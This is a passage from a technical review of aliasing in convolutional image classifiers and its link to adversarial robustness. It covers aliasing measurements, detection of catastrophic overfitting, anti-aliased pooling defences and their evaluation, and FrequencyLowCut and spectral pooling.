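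The standard networks had no robust accuracy against AutoAttack and much more aliasing than the adversarially trained ones. For WideResNet-28-10, the correlations between aliasing and robust accuracy were strongly negative:

| Place of measurement | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Second layer, main path | −0.87 |
| Second layer, shortcut | −0.97 |
| Third layer, main path | −0.77 |
| Third layer, shortcut | −0.91 |

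These correlations are less informative than they look, because the data form two clusters. Standard networks have high aliasing and zero robustness, while adversarially trained ones have low aliasing and considerable robustness. Any property that adversarial training consistently changes would correlate strongly with robustness, even if it had no effect on it. The robust networks also differ in training method and, in some cases, in the amount of data used.

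A more useful question is whether aliasing predicts robustness among adversarially trained networks. Grabinski also trained several versions of PreAct-ResNet-18 and tested them with PGD. "Free" adversarial training, listed in the table below, saves time by using each gradient to update both the attack and the weights.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Aliasing in second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
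| Standard | 93.29% | 0% | 12.12 |
| FGSM, full run | 90.85% | 7.05% | 9.31 |
| FGSM, stopped by PGD check | 80.16% | 39.76% | 6.14 |
| FGSM, stopped by aliasing rule | 82.91% | 52.43% | 5.78 |
| "Free" adversarial training | 83.86% | 48.10% | 5.62 |
| PGD | 85.06% | 56.37% | 6.30 |
| Recipe from research on robust overfitting | 84.58% | 46.70% | 3.99 |

Among the five adversarially trained networks other than the full FGSM run, which suffered catastrophic overfitting, the most robust had the most aliasing, and the one with the least aliasing ranked fourth in robustness. The correlation across these five is about 0.2, too weak to be meaningful in such a small sample. Low aliasing distinguishes robust networks from non-robust ones, but it does not predict which robust networks are more robust than others.

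The two standard WideResNets point the same way. The one from RobustBench aliased less than the one that Grabinski trained, yet neither had any robust accuracy. (An attack with a smaller budget might have revealed a difference between them.)

In PreAct-ResNet-18, the robust networks aliased less than the standard ones in the second and third layers, but not significantly less in the fourth. Grabinski suggests that early maps preserve the spatial structure of the image, while deep maps are sparse and encode more abstract features, which may be harder to disrupt. The raw values can be compared between networks within one layer, but not across layers, because the measure adds up more frequencies for larger maps.

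The lower aliasing may also be just a side effect of adversarial training, which could make networks less sensitive to fine detail in general. If so, reducing aliasing by other means would not necessarily make a network robust.

The perturbations fit either account. Grabinski found that AutoAttack's perturbations against robust networks lay mostly in the low Fourier frequencies, while those against standard networks could lie in the low, middle or high frequencies. Grabinski suspects that attacks on standard networks use aliasing to turn fine patterns into coarse ones. But an attacker would also avoid high frequencies if the network had become insensitive to them for any other reason, so we cannot tell from the spectra what happens at the strided layers.

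### Pooling layers and fully connected networks

A small experiment on handwritten digits gives a cleaner comparison because its networks differed only in how they downsampled. Grabinski trained each version three times and attacked it with AutoAttack, using an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3. The table shows the means and standard deviations.

| Downsampling | Training | Robust accuracy | Aliasing |
|---|---|---|---|
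| Strided convolution | Standard | 0% | 8.91 ± 2.17 |
| Max pooling | Standard | 0% | 29.07 ± 2.10 |
| Average pooling | Standard | 0% | 18.50 ± 0.95 |
| Strided convolution | FGSM | 54.97% ± 38.98 | 9.15 ± 5.42 |
| Max pooling | FGSM | 25.05% ± 10.21 | 11.49 ± 0.98 |
| Average pooling | FGSM | 55.86% ± 35.55 | 16.75 ± 2.11 |

With standard training, aliasing varied threefold but robust accuracy was always zero, although the large attack budget may have hidden smaller differences in robustness. With FGSM training, average pooling had the most aliasing and strided convolution the least, but their robust accuracy was about the same. The ranking of the pooling methods is unreliable because results varied greatly between runs, probably due to catastrophic overfitting in some of them.

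Average pooling had about twice as much measured aliasing as a strided convolution, even though it blurs before subsampling. The convolution may have learned a better filter, or it may have produced smaller values. The measure cannot distinguish between the two.

Grabinski also compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one that had the same number of layers and about 40,000 parameters. The fully connected network does not subsample a spatial grid, so it cannot alias in the same sense. After standard training, it classified 97.68% of unmodified digits correctly but had no robust accuracy. The convolutional network was more robust at small perturbation budgets, but the fully connected network was more robust above 0.07. Attacks fooled both almost completely above 0.1.

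The perturbations against the convolutional network formed fine patterns across the whole image, while those against the fully connected network formed blocks concentrated on the digit. Subsampling may have contributed to the fine patterns, but so may the convolutional network's small kernels and shared weights. The experiment confirms that a network can be highly vulnerable without subsampling, as Goodfellow and colleagues had found for a shallow classifier.

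### Aliasing during catastrophic overfitting

Tracking one network through training avoids the differences in design and training method that complicate the earlier comparisons. Grabinski measured aliasing on 100 random images after each epoch (one pass through the training images). During FGSM training, aliasing rose sharply when accuracy against PGD collapsed, and it stayed high afterwards. The collapse came around epoch 60 to 70 in the WideResNet and around epoch 180 in PreAct-ResNet-18. After the collapse, AutoAttack's perturbations also shifted towards higher frequencies.

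The jump in aliasing coincided with the collapse, but activations may have grown at the same moment, which would raise Grabinski's measure even if the proportion of high frequencies stayed the same. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reproduced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer and four filters. The filter responsible for the collapse grew considerably in magnitude afterwards, while an ordinary filter tracked for comparison only shrank. Grabinski's own networks also became more confident after the collapse, including in their wrong answers. This is consistent with larger activations, but it does not show that they grew in the second layer, where the jump in aliasing was clearest.

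The jump may also appear so early in the network for a more general reason. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* that the collapse distorts earlier layers sooner and more severely than later ones. Many measures of a layer's behaviour might therefore change most in the early layers, even if they are unrelated to aliasing.

Even if aliasing is only a symptom, it can serve as a warning. Grabinski's stopping rule works as follows:

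1. After each epoch, measure aliasing in the second layer and average the values for the main path and the shortcut.
2. Compare the result with the median of the values recorded so far.
3. If it exceeds the median by more than 33%, stop and return to the weights from the previous epoch.

The median helps because the measure is higher for textured images than for smooth ones. In five training runs, every threshold between 30% and 35% selected the same epoch as a test with PGD. Grabinski chose 33% after examining these runs, so they do not show that the threshold would work for another network or dataset.

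The rule takes about 903 milliseconds per epoch, 31% less than the PGD test's 1,316, but this saves only about 80 seconds over 200 epochs. The PGD test already takes little compute. *Fast is better than free* (2020), which named catastrophic overfitting, found that a five-step PGD attack on a single batch of training images can be enough to detect it. The PGD test also measures robustness directly, so it is the safer choice when time is not critical.

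In the table of training methods, the network stopped by the aliasing rule was 12.7 points more robust than the one stopped by PGD. Better detection is unlikely to explain the gap, since the two tests chose the same epoch in all five runs used to set the threshold. The networks in the table probably stopped at different stages of training. Grabinski notes that early stopping in general can end training before a network has finished learning.

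Measurements taken once per epoch also cannot show whether aliasing rises before robustness falls. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network every 25 batches and found that the collapse took about 75 batches. None of the per-epoch statistics Pan tried gave a consistent warning. A rule that checks once per epoch will therefore probably detect the collapse only after it has happened, which is why it needs the saved weights. Measuring aliasing every few batches would show which change comes first, but would not by itself show whether aliasing causes the collapse.

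### Aliasing and the stability of a strided layer

None of these measurements says how much aliasing could increase a layer's sensitivity. Haider, Lostanlen and colleagues (2025), in *Aliasing in Convnets*, address this with frame theory, which studies how well a set of linear measurements preserves a signal. They consider a strided convolution with $M$ one-dimensional kernels and no activation function. If $\Theta x$ denotes all of its output maps for an input $x$, its stability depends on two constants, $A$ and $B$:

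$$A\|x\|^2 \le \|\Theta x\|^2 \le B\|x\|^2.$$

Because the layer is linear, adding a perturbation $\delta$ to the input changes the output by $\Theta\delta$, whose $L_2$ norm is at most $\sqrt{B}\,\|\delta\|$. A small $B$ limits how much an $L_2$ attacker can change the layer's output. If $A$ is greater than zero, different inputs give different outputs, so the layer loses no information.

For a signal of length $L$ and a stride of $d$, Haider and colleagues define

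$$G_n[k] = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\hat w_j[k]\,\overline{\hat w_j[k-nL/d]},$$

where $\hat w_j$ is the Fourier transform of kernel $j$ and the bar denotes the complex conjugate. $G_0$ is the layer's overall response to each frequency. The other $G_n$ are the aliasing terms, which describe how the kernels jointly respond to pairs of frequencies that the stride folds together. The constants can then be estimated as

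$$A = \min_k\Bigl(G_0[k]-\sum_{n=1}^{d-1}|G_n[k]|\Bigr), \qquad B = \max_k\Bigl(G_0[k]+\sum_{n=1}^{d-1}|G_n[k]|\Bigr).$$

The estimate of $A$ is useful only if it is positive. Large aliasing terms widen the gap between the two estimates. $A$ and $B$ can be equal only if the response is the same at every frequency and all the aliasing terms are zero.

For example, take the layer with one kernel for even positions and one for odd positions. With the even kernel alone, $G_0$ and $G_1$ both equal 1/2, so $A=0$ and $B=1$. The layer discards anything at odd positions and passes everything at even positions at full strength. Adding the odd kernel raises $G_0$ to 1 and lowers $G_1$ to 0, so $A$ and $B$ both equal 1.

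Grabinski's measure would still detect aliasing in this layer, because it is computed separately for each map. A network with a positive value may therefore still be able to distinguish fine detail from coarse structure.

The formula also limits the effect of aliasing, because no aliasing term can exceed the largest value of $G_0$ (by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). With a stride of two, aliasing can therefore at most double $B$ in one dimension and quadruple it in two, where four frequencies fold together. Since the $L_2$ change in the output depends on $\sqrt{B}$, aliasing in two dimensions can at most double that change compared with a layer that has the same response and no aliasing terms. This matches the earlier example in which an attacker halved the norm of a perturbation by changing only the pixels that survive subsampling. Over five halvings of resolution, the factor could reach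 32, but only if the perturbation took the worst possible form at each one.

For randomly initialised kernels whose length is a multiple of the stride, the aliasing terms have mean zero. With $M$ kernels and weights scaled so that the expected response is 1, the variance of these terms lies between $1/M$ and $2/M$. A typical term is therefore less than a tenth of the response when there are 256 kernels. This fits Ribeiro and Schön's finding that extra feature maps helped with the frequency task. The estimates become much looser inside a network, because a layer with $C$ input maps and stride $d$ behaves like a single-input layer with stride $Cd$. With 128 input maps and a stride of two, there are 255 aliasing terms, whose sizes could add up to more than ten times the response.

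Haider and colleagues also propose training penalties that push the aliasing terms towards zero and even out the response. In tests on isolated random layers, the penalties made $A$ and $B$ nearly equal and were up to 32 times faster to compute than a standard penalty. They did not test the penalties in larger applications, so any benefit for adversarial robustness is still hypothetical.

Blurring with a low-pass filter before subsampling removes aliasing by discarding high frequencies, which makes $A$ zero or close to it. An even response instead preserves those frequencies, including any perturbation they contain, and relies on the feature maps together to keep different frequencies distinct.

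A limit on each layer's sensitivity may not predict the robustness of the whole network. A layer's norm bounds how much the layer can enlarge a change in its input. *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compared these norms in standard networks and in networks trained with three robust methods. The norms were generally similar, but in two of the designs the robust networks had much larger ones. The change that a layer enlarges most may be one that no small perturbation of the image can produce, or one that has no effect on the output of later layers.

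## Anti-aliased pooling and activations as a defence

If attacks exploit aliasing, a network with less of it should be harder to fool. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba tested this in 2022 by modifying every kind of layer that can alias and attacking the resulting networks. Even without adversarial training, these networks did much better than ordinary ones under small perturbations, but the advantage nearly vanished under larger perturbations. The study used only FGSM and a 20-step PGD, so some of the reported robustness may not hold against stronger attacks.

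### A hidden picture in a strided layer

The study's motivating example is a toy system with one filter, which subtracts from each pixel its right-hand neighbour. A stride of two then keeps the results in even rows and even columns. The attacker picks a target picture $T$, with values between 0 and 1, and adds the following to the pixel in row $n$ and column $m$:

$$\delta[n,m] = \varepsilon\,(-1)^{n+m}\,T[n,m].$$

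The sign alternates like the colours of a chessboard, so at $\varepsilon = 16/255$ a viewer sees almost nothing. But neighbouring pixels change in opposite directions, so the filter adds the sizes of their changes:

$$\delta[n,m]-\delta[n,m+1] = \varepsilon(-1)^{n+m}\bigl(T[n,m]+T[n,m+1]\bigr) \approx 2\varepsilon(-1)^{n+m}\,T[n,m].$$

In even rows and columns the sign is always positive. The stride therefore removes the alternation and leaves a copy of the target picture with strength $2\varepsilon$, about an eighth of the full brightness range. The clean output is close to zero wherever the image is smooth, so the copy stands out. (It looks even more dramatic in the published figure, which stretches the contrast.)

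Aliasing gave an $L_\infty$ attacker no extra strength in the earlier flat-signal example, but it does here because the filter ignores uniform brightness and responds most strongly to the finest patterns. To shift the whole output by $2\varepsilon$ without aliasing, the attacker would need a brightness ramp that changes by $2\varepsilon$ at every pixel. Such a ramp would go from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ in one step and could not continue within the allowed range. Aliasing can therefore help an $L_\infty$ attacker when a layer amplifies high frequencies before subsampling.

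### Reducing aliasing in ReLU

ReLU puts a sharp corner into a smooth signal wherever the signal crosses zero, and a corner contains arbitrarily high frequencies. For example, the wave of frequency 3/8 from the background section has samples 1, −0.71, 0, 0.71, −1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, which ReLU turns into 1, 0, 0, 0.71, 0, 0.71, 0, 0. Applied to the continuous wave, ReLU would produce only a constant and waves at multiples of 3/8. But the new samples also contain a wave of frequency 1/4 with an amplitude of 0.25, most of which is the alias of a component at 3/4.

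Michaeli and colleagues later avoided this by using a polynomial activation, which raises the highest frequency at most as many times as its degree. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba keep ReLU and use a polynomial only to estimate how much room its new frequencies need. Activations usually follow a normalisation layer, so they assume normally distributed inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. The best approximation of degree four is then

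$$p(t) = \frac{t}{2} - \frac{t^4-18t^2-9}{24\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

Its mean squared error is below 1%, although that still means an error of nearly 10% in amplitude.

If a layer enlarges the feature map by a factor $U$ and removes all frequencies above $1/(2L)$ cycles per original position, the polynomial causes no aliasing as long as $UL \ge 4$. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba chose $U=2$ because memory use grows with $U^2$. This requires $L=2$, which discards the upper half of the frequency range along each axis. The modified layer enlarges the map, blurs it, applies ReLU, blurs again and shrinks the map to its original size.

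They also state that the squared aliasing error of any activation is at most twice the squared error of its polynomial approximation. They reason that only the part the polynomial misses can alias, and that each frequency in that part adds to the error twice, once because it is missing and once because it reappears in the wrong place. The factor of two is slightly too small, because several frequencies can fold onto the same one and reinforce each other. In the eight-sample example, the squared aliasing error is about 2.4 times the squared approximation error, though this makes little difference to the choice of filter.

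The reliance on typical inputs matters more. At an input of 5, the polynomial gives −0.26 where ReLU gives 5, and attackers look for unusual inputs. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba recognise the problem: if a feature map consists mostly of high frequencies, even a small aliasing error can be large compared with the low-frequency signal. They therefore add a second modification, the quantile-adjusted ReLU:

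$$\text{QReLU}_q(Z) = \max\bigl(Z+\max(-Z_q,0),\,0\bigr).$$

Here $Z_q$ is the value below which a share $q$ of the feature map's values lie. With $q=0.4$, the layer raises the whole map, if necessary, until about 60% of its values pass through ReLU without being set to zero. For normally distributed values, the shift is about 0.25. It is much larger for a map that is negative almost everywhere, such as one that responds to a feature at a single spot. Ordinary ReLU would set nearly all of such a map to zero.

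The justification for QReLU is an analogy between ReLU and an irregular sampler. ReLU keeps positive values and discards negative ones, so keeping more values should distort the signal less. But moving ReLU's corner does not smooth it, so the layer still creates arbitrarily high frequencies. QReLU may improve robustness for reasons that have little to do with aliasing.

### Subsampling and max pooling

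Blurring just before subsampling, as in blur pooling, reduces aliasing in a strided convolution. With a stride of $S$, the blur is meant to remove frequencies above $1/(2S)$.

Max pooling needs a blur on each side of the maximum:

$$\text{AAPool}_{K} = \text{Subsample}_K \circ \text{Blur}_{1/(2K)} \circ \text{Max}_K \circ \text{Blur}_{1/(2K)}.$$

Zhang's blur pooling blurs only after the maximum, which is too late to remove the alternating pattern in the flat-signal example. A blur before the maximum removes it. No low-degree polynomial approximates the maximum well, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba instead set the strength of this first blur by treating max pooling as a sampler that keeps about one value from each $K$ by $K$ block. In practice they also enlarge the map by a factor of two before pooling, which allows a weaker first blur.

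The kernels have only three to seven weights in each direction, depending on the size of the map. On CIFAR-10, they have seven for maps 32 pixels wide, five for maps 16 pixels wide and three for smaller maps. Like Zhang's short kernels, these kernels reduce aliasing without eliminating it.

### Robustness without adversarial training

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba trained VGG-11, a simple 11-layer network, and the deeper ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, which has 64-by-64-pixel images. They compared five versions of each network: an ordinary one, one with a single five-pixel-wide blur applied to the input image, one with anti-aliasing throughout, one with PGD adversarial training, and one with both adversarial training and anti-aliasing in the first two of its five blocks.

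The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The $L_\infty$ budgets are in units of 1/255. The study gives no unit for its $L_2$ budgets, so those results can be compared only with each other.

| Version | Clean | PGD $L_\infty$, 2 | PGD $L_\infty$, 4 | PGD $L_\infty$, 8 | PGD $L_2$, 2 | PGD $L_2$, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.63% | 11.73% | 0.39% | 0% | 8.88% | 0% |
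| Input blur | 90.80% | 29.66% | 3.97% | 0.03% | 30.49% | 0.11% |
| Anti-aliased | 87.44% | 61.67% | 25.71% | 5.65% | 67.38% | 14.43% |
| Adversarial training | 83.58% | 74.66% | 63.85% | 42.08% | 69.07% | 22.28% |
| Combined | 82.95% | 74.20% | 62.63% | 39.50% | 74.64% | 38.29% |

At an attack budget of 2/255, anti-aliasing raised accuracy under attack by 50 points and lowered accuracy on clean images by 6 points. At 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, the anti-aliased network's accuracy under attack was 5.65%, compared with 42.08% for adversarial training. An attacker with the usual budget can therefore do nearly as well without exploiting whatever weakness anti-aliasing removes.

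The other three combinations of network and dataset show smaller gains:

| Network and dataset | Version | Clean | PGD $L_\infty$, 2 | PGD $L_\infty$, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 86.48% | 30.58% | 0.03% |
| | Anti-aliased | 83.13% | 54.75% | 1.84% |
| | Adversarial training | 75.35% | 64.67% | 29.90% |
| VGG-11, TinyImageNet | Ordinary | 54.97% | 4.23% | 0.02% |
| | Anti-aliased | 39.52% | 14.01% | 0.09% |
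| | Adversarial training | 43.95% | 32.15% | 9.51% |
| ResNet-50, TinyImageNet | Ordinary | 66.61% | 4.04% | 0.01% |
| | Anti-aliased | 48.53% | 21.83% | 0.34% |
| | Adversarial training | 55.57% | 45.41% | 18.75% |

On TinyImageNet, anti-aliasing did worse than adversarial training on both clean and robust accuracy. It lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 18 points, compared with 11 for adversarial training, and gave less than half as much robust accuracy at the smallest perturbation budget in the table. Its remaining advantage is training speed. Anti-aliasing usually lengthened training by 10% to 30% (60% for ResNet-50 on TinyImageNet), whereas adversarial training usually added 200% to 300%.

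### Which modifications matter

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba applied anti-aliasing to only the first few blocks to see where it helps. Anti-aliasing two or three blocks gave the best or nearly the best robustness at a perturbation budget of 2 in all but one case, ResNet-50 on TinyImageNet under PGD. Robustness always peaked by the fourth block. This fits Grabinski's finding that robust and standard networks differ in aliasing mainly in their earlier layers. It would also fit a simpler explanation, that the early blurs weaken the perturbation itself before it can do much damage.

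The network with a blurred input partly tests that account, because a single blur on the image cannot stop later layers from creating and aliasing new high frequencies. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it still improved ResNet-50 by 18 points, compared with 50 for full anti-aliasing. On TinyImageNet it made almost no difference. Filtering the image alone therefore cannot explain all the gains, but a closer control would apply the same number of blurs where they do not prevent aliasing. The study also doesn't measure how much aliasing remained in the modified networks.

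A separate experiment on CIFAR-10 compared the blurs with QReLU. In VGG-11, the blurs alone gave about as much robustness as the combination. In ResNet-50, the blurs alone gave much less robustness than the combination, and QReLU alone gave only small gains. ResNet-50's large improvement thus depends on combining the blurs with QReLU, the component least closely related to aliasing.

### Combined with adversarial training

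Adding anti-aliasing to adversarial training raised accuracy under both $L_2$ attacks for all four combinations of network and dataset. The table shows accuracy under PGD at a budget of 8, with adversarial training alone and with both:

| Network and dataset | $L_2$, alone | $L_2$, combined | $L_\infty$, alone | $L_\infty$, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 33.74% | 37.07% | 29.90% | 28.90% |
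| VGG-11, TinyImageNet | 20.61% | 33.62% | 9.51% | 7.92% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 22.28% | 38.29% | 42.08% | 39.50% |
| ResNet-50, TinyImageNet | 26.29% | 47.10% | 18.75% | 15.48% |

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba describe the $L_\infty$ results as statistically equal, but their results tables give no margins of error, and the combined version has lower robust accuracy in all four cases. For ResNet-50 on TinyImageNet, robust accuracy falls by about a sixth. They suggest that adversarial training with $L_\infty$ attacks partly overfits to those attacks, and that anti-aliasing helps the resulting robustness carry over to $L_2$ attacks.

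Results could plausibly differ between the two budgets, because an $L_2$ attacker can use a smaller perturbation by changing only the pixels that survive subsampling. But the earlier stability analysis limited that reduction to a factor of two per layer in two dimensions, and some $L_2$ results look too good. As FGSM's $L_2$ budget rose from 0 to 8, the accuracy of the combined ResNet-50 on TinyImageNet fell only from 57.01% to 54.43%. The study's project page describes the combined model as "almost completely impervious" to both $L_2$ attacks, though PGD lowered its accuracy by ten points.

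### Whether the attacks were strong enough

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists an accuracy curve that barely falls as the attack budget grows among the symptoms of defences that make gradients misleading, because a much larger budget should make attacks much more successful. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends raising the budget until the attack succeeds on every image. The study's curves stop at a budget of 8, where the combined network still classifies about half of the images correctly.

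The budget was large enough to matter, since PGD at the same $L_2$ budget cut the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy to 0.40%. The step size may have been part of the problem. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba ran PGD with a software library's default settings, changing only the budget and the number of steps. In that library, which *Torchattacks* (2020) describes, the step size is a separate setting, so a larger budget does not automatically lengthen the steps. Step size can't be the whole explanation, because the same attack kept becoming more effective against adversarial training alone. Still, Carlini and colleagues warn that default settings suit existing defences and may fail against a new one.

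The results for FGSM give a more concrete reason for doubt. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats a large drop in accuracy from a single-step attack to a stronger one as a sign of gradient masking. These are the $L_2$ results for VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8:

| Version | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.66% | 0.28% |
| Anti-aliased | 48.86% | 4.28% |
| Adversarial training | 41.32% | 33.74% |

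The anti-aliased network appears more robust than the adversarially trained one under FGSM, but nearly all of that robustness disappears under PGD. Anti-aliasing made the gradient at the original image much less useful for finding perturbations that fool the network, but most of those perturbations still existed. Since 20-step PGD found so many that single-step FGSM missed, a better attack might find even more.

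As mentioned in the background section, Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba reply that their layers are fully differentiable, and they argue that the network would not have trained properly if its gradients were masked. But training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, while an attack uses the gradient with respect to the pixels, so good progress in training does not guarantee that the pixel gradient leads to the worst perturbation within the budget. Differentiability means only that the gradient describes very small changes correctly.

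QReLU may have this problem. Its shift is a quantile of the whole feature map, but a quantile equals one value in the map or a mixture of two that are adjacent in rank, so the gradient of the shift passes through only those values. If a perturbation reorders the values so that a different one sets the shift, the old gradient no longer applies. Whether this hinders attacks is not yet known, and testing QReLU with an attack that doesn't use gradients could help to find out.

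Carlini and colleagues list several such checks, including gradient-free attacks, perturbations transferred from a similar network, and doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack has converged. They also advise against testing only with the attack used in training, which may have made the adversarially trained networks look more robust than they are in the $L_\infty$ comparison. The study reports none of these checks. Even passing all of them would not be conclusive. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a defence that showed none of the five usual symptoms but was still vulnerable to an attack adapted to its randomness, and *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) found four more defences whose overestimated robustness the same tests did not expose.

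AutoAttack would probably lower the figures, but it is hard to predict by how much. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, found that AutoAttack reduced nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy. The $L_\infty$ results for anti-aliasing alone are the most credible part of the anti-aliasing study, because accuracy falls steeply as the perturbation budget grows, as expected. The gain at 2/255 is large enough that some of it may well survive AutoAttack, but the 5.65% at 8/255 could easily disappear. The $L_2$ gains of the combined defence need a stronger test before they can count as evidence about aliasing.

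### Later work on input gradients

In the same group's next robustness study, *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) used a much stricter evaluation but a different defence. They trained networks on unmodified images and penalised the size of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels, so that a slight change to the image would have little immediate effect on the loss. On ImageNet at 4/255, a transformer trained this way reached 51.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 56.12% for adversarial training. The same network with ordinary training had no robust accuracy even at 1/255.

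This time Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues worked through Carlini and colleagues' checklist. Doubling the steps of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised its success rate by only 0.02 points, transferred perturbations were weaker than direct ones, and accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the budget grew. They also show how much measured accuracy can depend on the attack, since an adversarially trained 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 had 48.85% accuracy under 50-step PGD with five restarts, a stronger attack than the one in the aliasing study, but 42.05% under AutoAttack.

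The activation function also mattered here, but for a different reason. With the gradient penalty, ResNet-50 reached 30.00% accuracy under AutoAttack using the smooth activation GELU, but only 6.82% using ReLU. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the difference to training, because minimising a penalty on gradients requires gradients that change smoothly, and ReLU's do not. With adversarial training, switching to GELU improved accuracy by only about one point.

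The 2024 paper neither retests the anti-aliased networks nor cites the aliasing study. Rodríguez Muñoz's 2024 thesis on the same gradient methods, *Adversarial robustness without perturbations*, does not mention aliasing in its abstract. The aliasing study had presented anti-aliasing as a structural defence that needs no special training. Two years later, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues left for future work the search for an architecture that is robust under normal training.

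## FrequencyLowCut pooling in fast adversarial training

A short blur leaves some aliasing because no short kernel can remove a whole band of frequencies. FrequencyLowCut (FLC) pooling removes the band directly by downsampling in the frequency domain. Grabinski and colleagues proposed it in 2022 as a remedy for catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of robustness that can occur during adversarial training with FGSM. In their main experiment, an 18-layer network with FLC pooling kept 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the same network with ordinary downsampling ended at zero. Most of that difference comes from avoiding catastrophic overfitting. Other fast training methods that avoid it reach higher robust accuracy with ordinary downsampling.

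### How FLC pooling works

To halve a feature map of $N$ by $N$ values, the layer takes four steps:

1. Compute the two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform. This gives an array with the zero frequency in the top left corner and the highest frequencies in the middle.
2. Rearrange the array so that the zero frequency is at the centre.
3. Keep the central block of $N/2$ by $N/2$ coefficients and discard the rest.
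4. Undo the rearrangement and apply the inverse transform at the smaller size.

The layer has no learned weights and no settings to tune. (The name refers to cutting out the low frequencies in order to keep them.)

The output is the same as that of an ideal low-pass filter followed by subsampling, which follows from the folding identity. In one dimension, subsampling by two averages each low-frequency coefficient with a high-frequency one. If a filter has set everything above the new Nyquist limit to zero, no high frequencies fold onto low ones, and the subsampled spectrum is the central block of the original, divided by two because there are half as many samples.

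In terms of positions instead of frequencies, the ideal filter is a convolution with a sinc kernel,

$$h[n] = \frac{\sin(\pi n/2)}{\pi n}, \qquad h[0]=\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Its weights are 0.5 at the centre, 0.32 one position away, 0 at two positions and −0.11 at three, and they continue to alternate and shrink without ever ending. A convolution layer can't hold an infinitely long kernel. The Fourier transform avoids the problem by treating the feature map as if it repeated, so the kernel wraps around the edges and each output value can depend on the whole map. (The negative weights also cause ripples near sharp edges, called ringing.)

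FLC pooling at least halves the $L_2$ norm of any change to a two-dimensional map, because the total energy is the same in the spatial and frequency domains and the small grid has a quarter as many values. Plain striding passes a perturbation at full strength if it lies entirely on the pixels that striding keeps. FLC pooling therefore removes the factor of two that aliasing can give an $L_2$ attacker at a single layer. It gives no such guarantee for $L_\infty$, because the absolute values of the sinc weights sum to more than one.

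### The two waves again

The waves of frequency 1/8 and 3/8 from the background section show how FLC pooling differs from plain striding. Their sum is 2, 0, 0, 0, −2, 0, 0, 0. Its transform, ordered by frequency from −1/2 to 3/8, is 0, 4, 0, 4, 0, 4, 0, 4. FLC pooling keeps the middle four values, 0, 4, 0, 4, at frequencies −1/4, −1/8, 0 and 1/8. Halving them and inverting the transform gives 1, 0, −1, 0, which is the slow wave alone. Plain striding gives 2, 0, −2, 0, because the fast wave folds onto the slow one and doubles it.

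Subtracting the fast wave instead of adding it leads to a worse error:

| Input | Plain striding | [1, 2, 1]/4 blur | FLC pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow wave | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0.85, 0, −0.85, 0 | 1, 0, −1, 0 |
| Slow plus fast | 2, 0, −2, 0 | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1, 0, −1, 0 |
| Slow minus fast | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.71, 0, −0.71, 0 | 1, 0, −1, 0 |

Plain striding now erases the slow wave completely. The blur weakens the slow wave to 85% and lets through 15% of the fast one. These two errors happen to cancel for the sum, so the blur gives the right answer there, but they add together when the sign is reversed.

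### Spectral pooling and F-pooling

Rippel, Snoek and Adams described the algorithm before it was used against attacks. In *Spectral Representations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015), they called it spectral pooling and aimed to preserve more information than max pooling does. Natural images have most of their power at low frequencies, so cropping the spectrum to those frequencies loses little of the image. Spectral pooling can also shrink a feature map to any size, whereas max pooling with a stride discards at least three quarters of the values each time. The paper's networks reached error rates of 8.6% on CIFAR-10 and 31.6% on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), which was competitive at the time.

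Zhendong Zhang (2021), in *Frequency Pooling*, used the same operation under the name F-pooling and connected it with aliasing and shifts. (Blur pooling is the work of a different Zhang, Richard.) The paper proves that no other alias-free downsampling method allows a better reconstruction of the original map. Write $x_l$ for the part of a map $x$ below the new limit and $x_h$ for the part above it. Enlarging an alias-free small map gives some signal $\hat x$ with no high frequencies. Low and high frequencies are orthogonal, so the squared error is

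$$\|\hat x - x\|^2 = \|\hat x - x_l\|^2 + \|x_h\|^2.$$

No method can reduce $\|x_h\|^2$, and F-pooling makes the other term zero.

The paper also proves that F-pooling is shift-equivariant, even for shifts of one pixel, if the pooled map is enlarged by the inverse procedure before the comparison. The guarantee covers only one pooling layer, because after that layer a one-pixel shift of the image becomes a half-pixel shift of the feature map, and ReLU does not treat half-pixel shifts consistently.

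The guarantee also requires circular padding. In an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 without shifted images, consistency with zero padding was 57.5% for F-pooling, 58.2% for blur pooling and 45.0% for ordinary downsampling. With circular padding, it was 84.3%, 65.7% and 59.9%, respectively.

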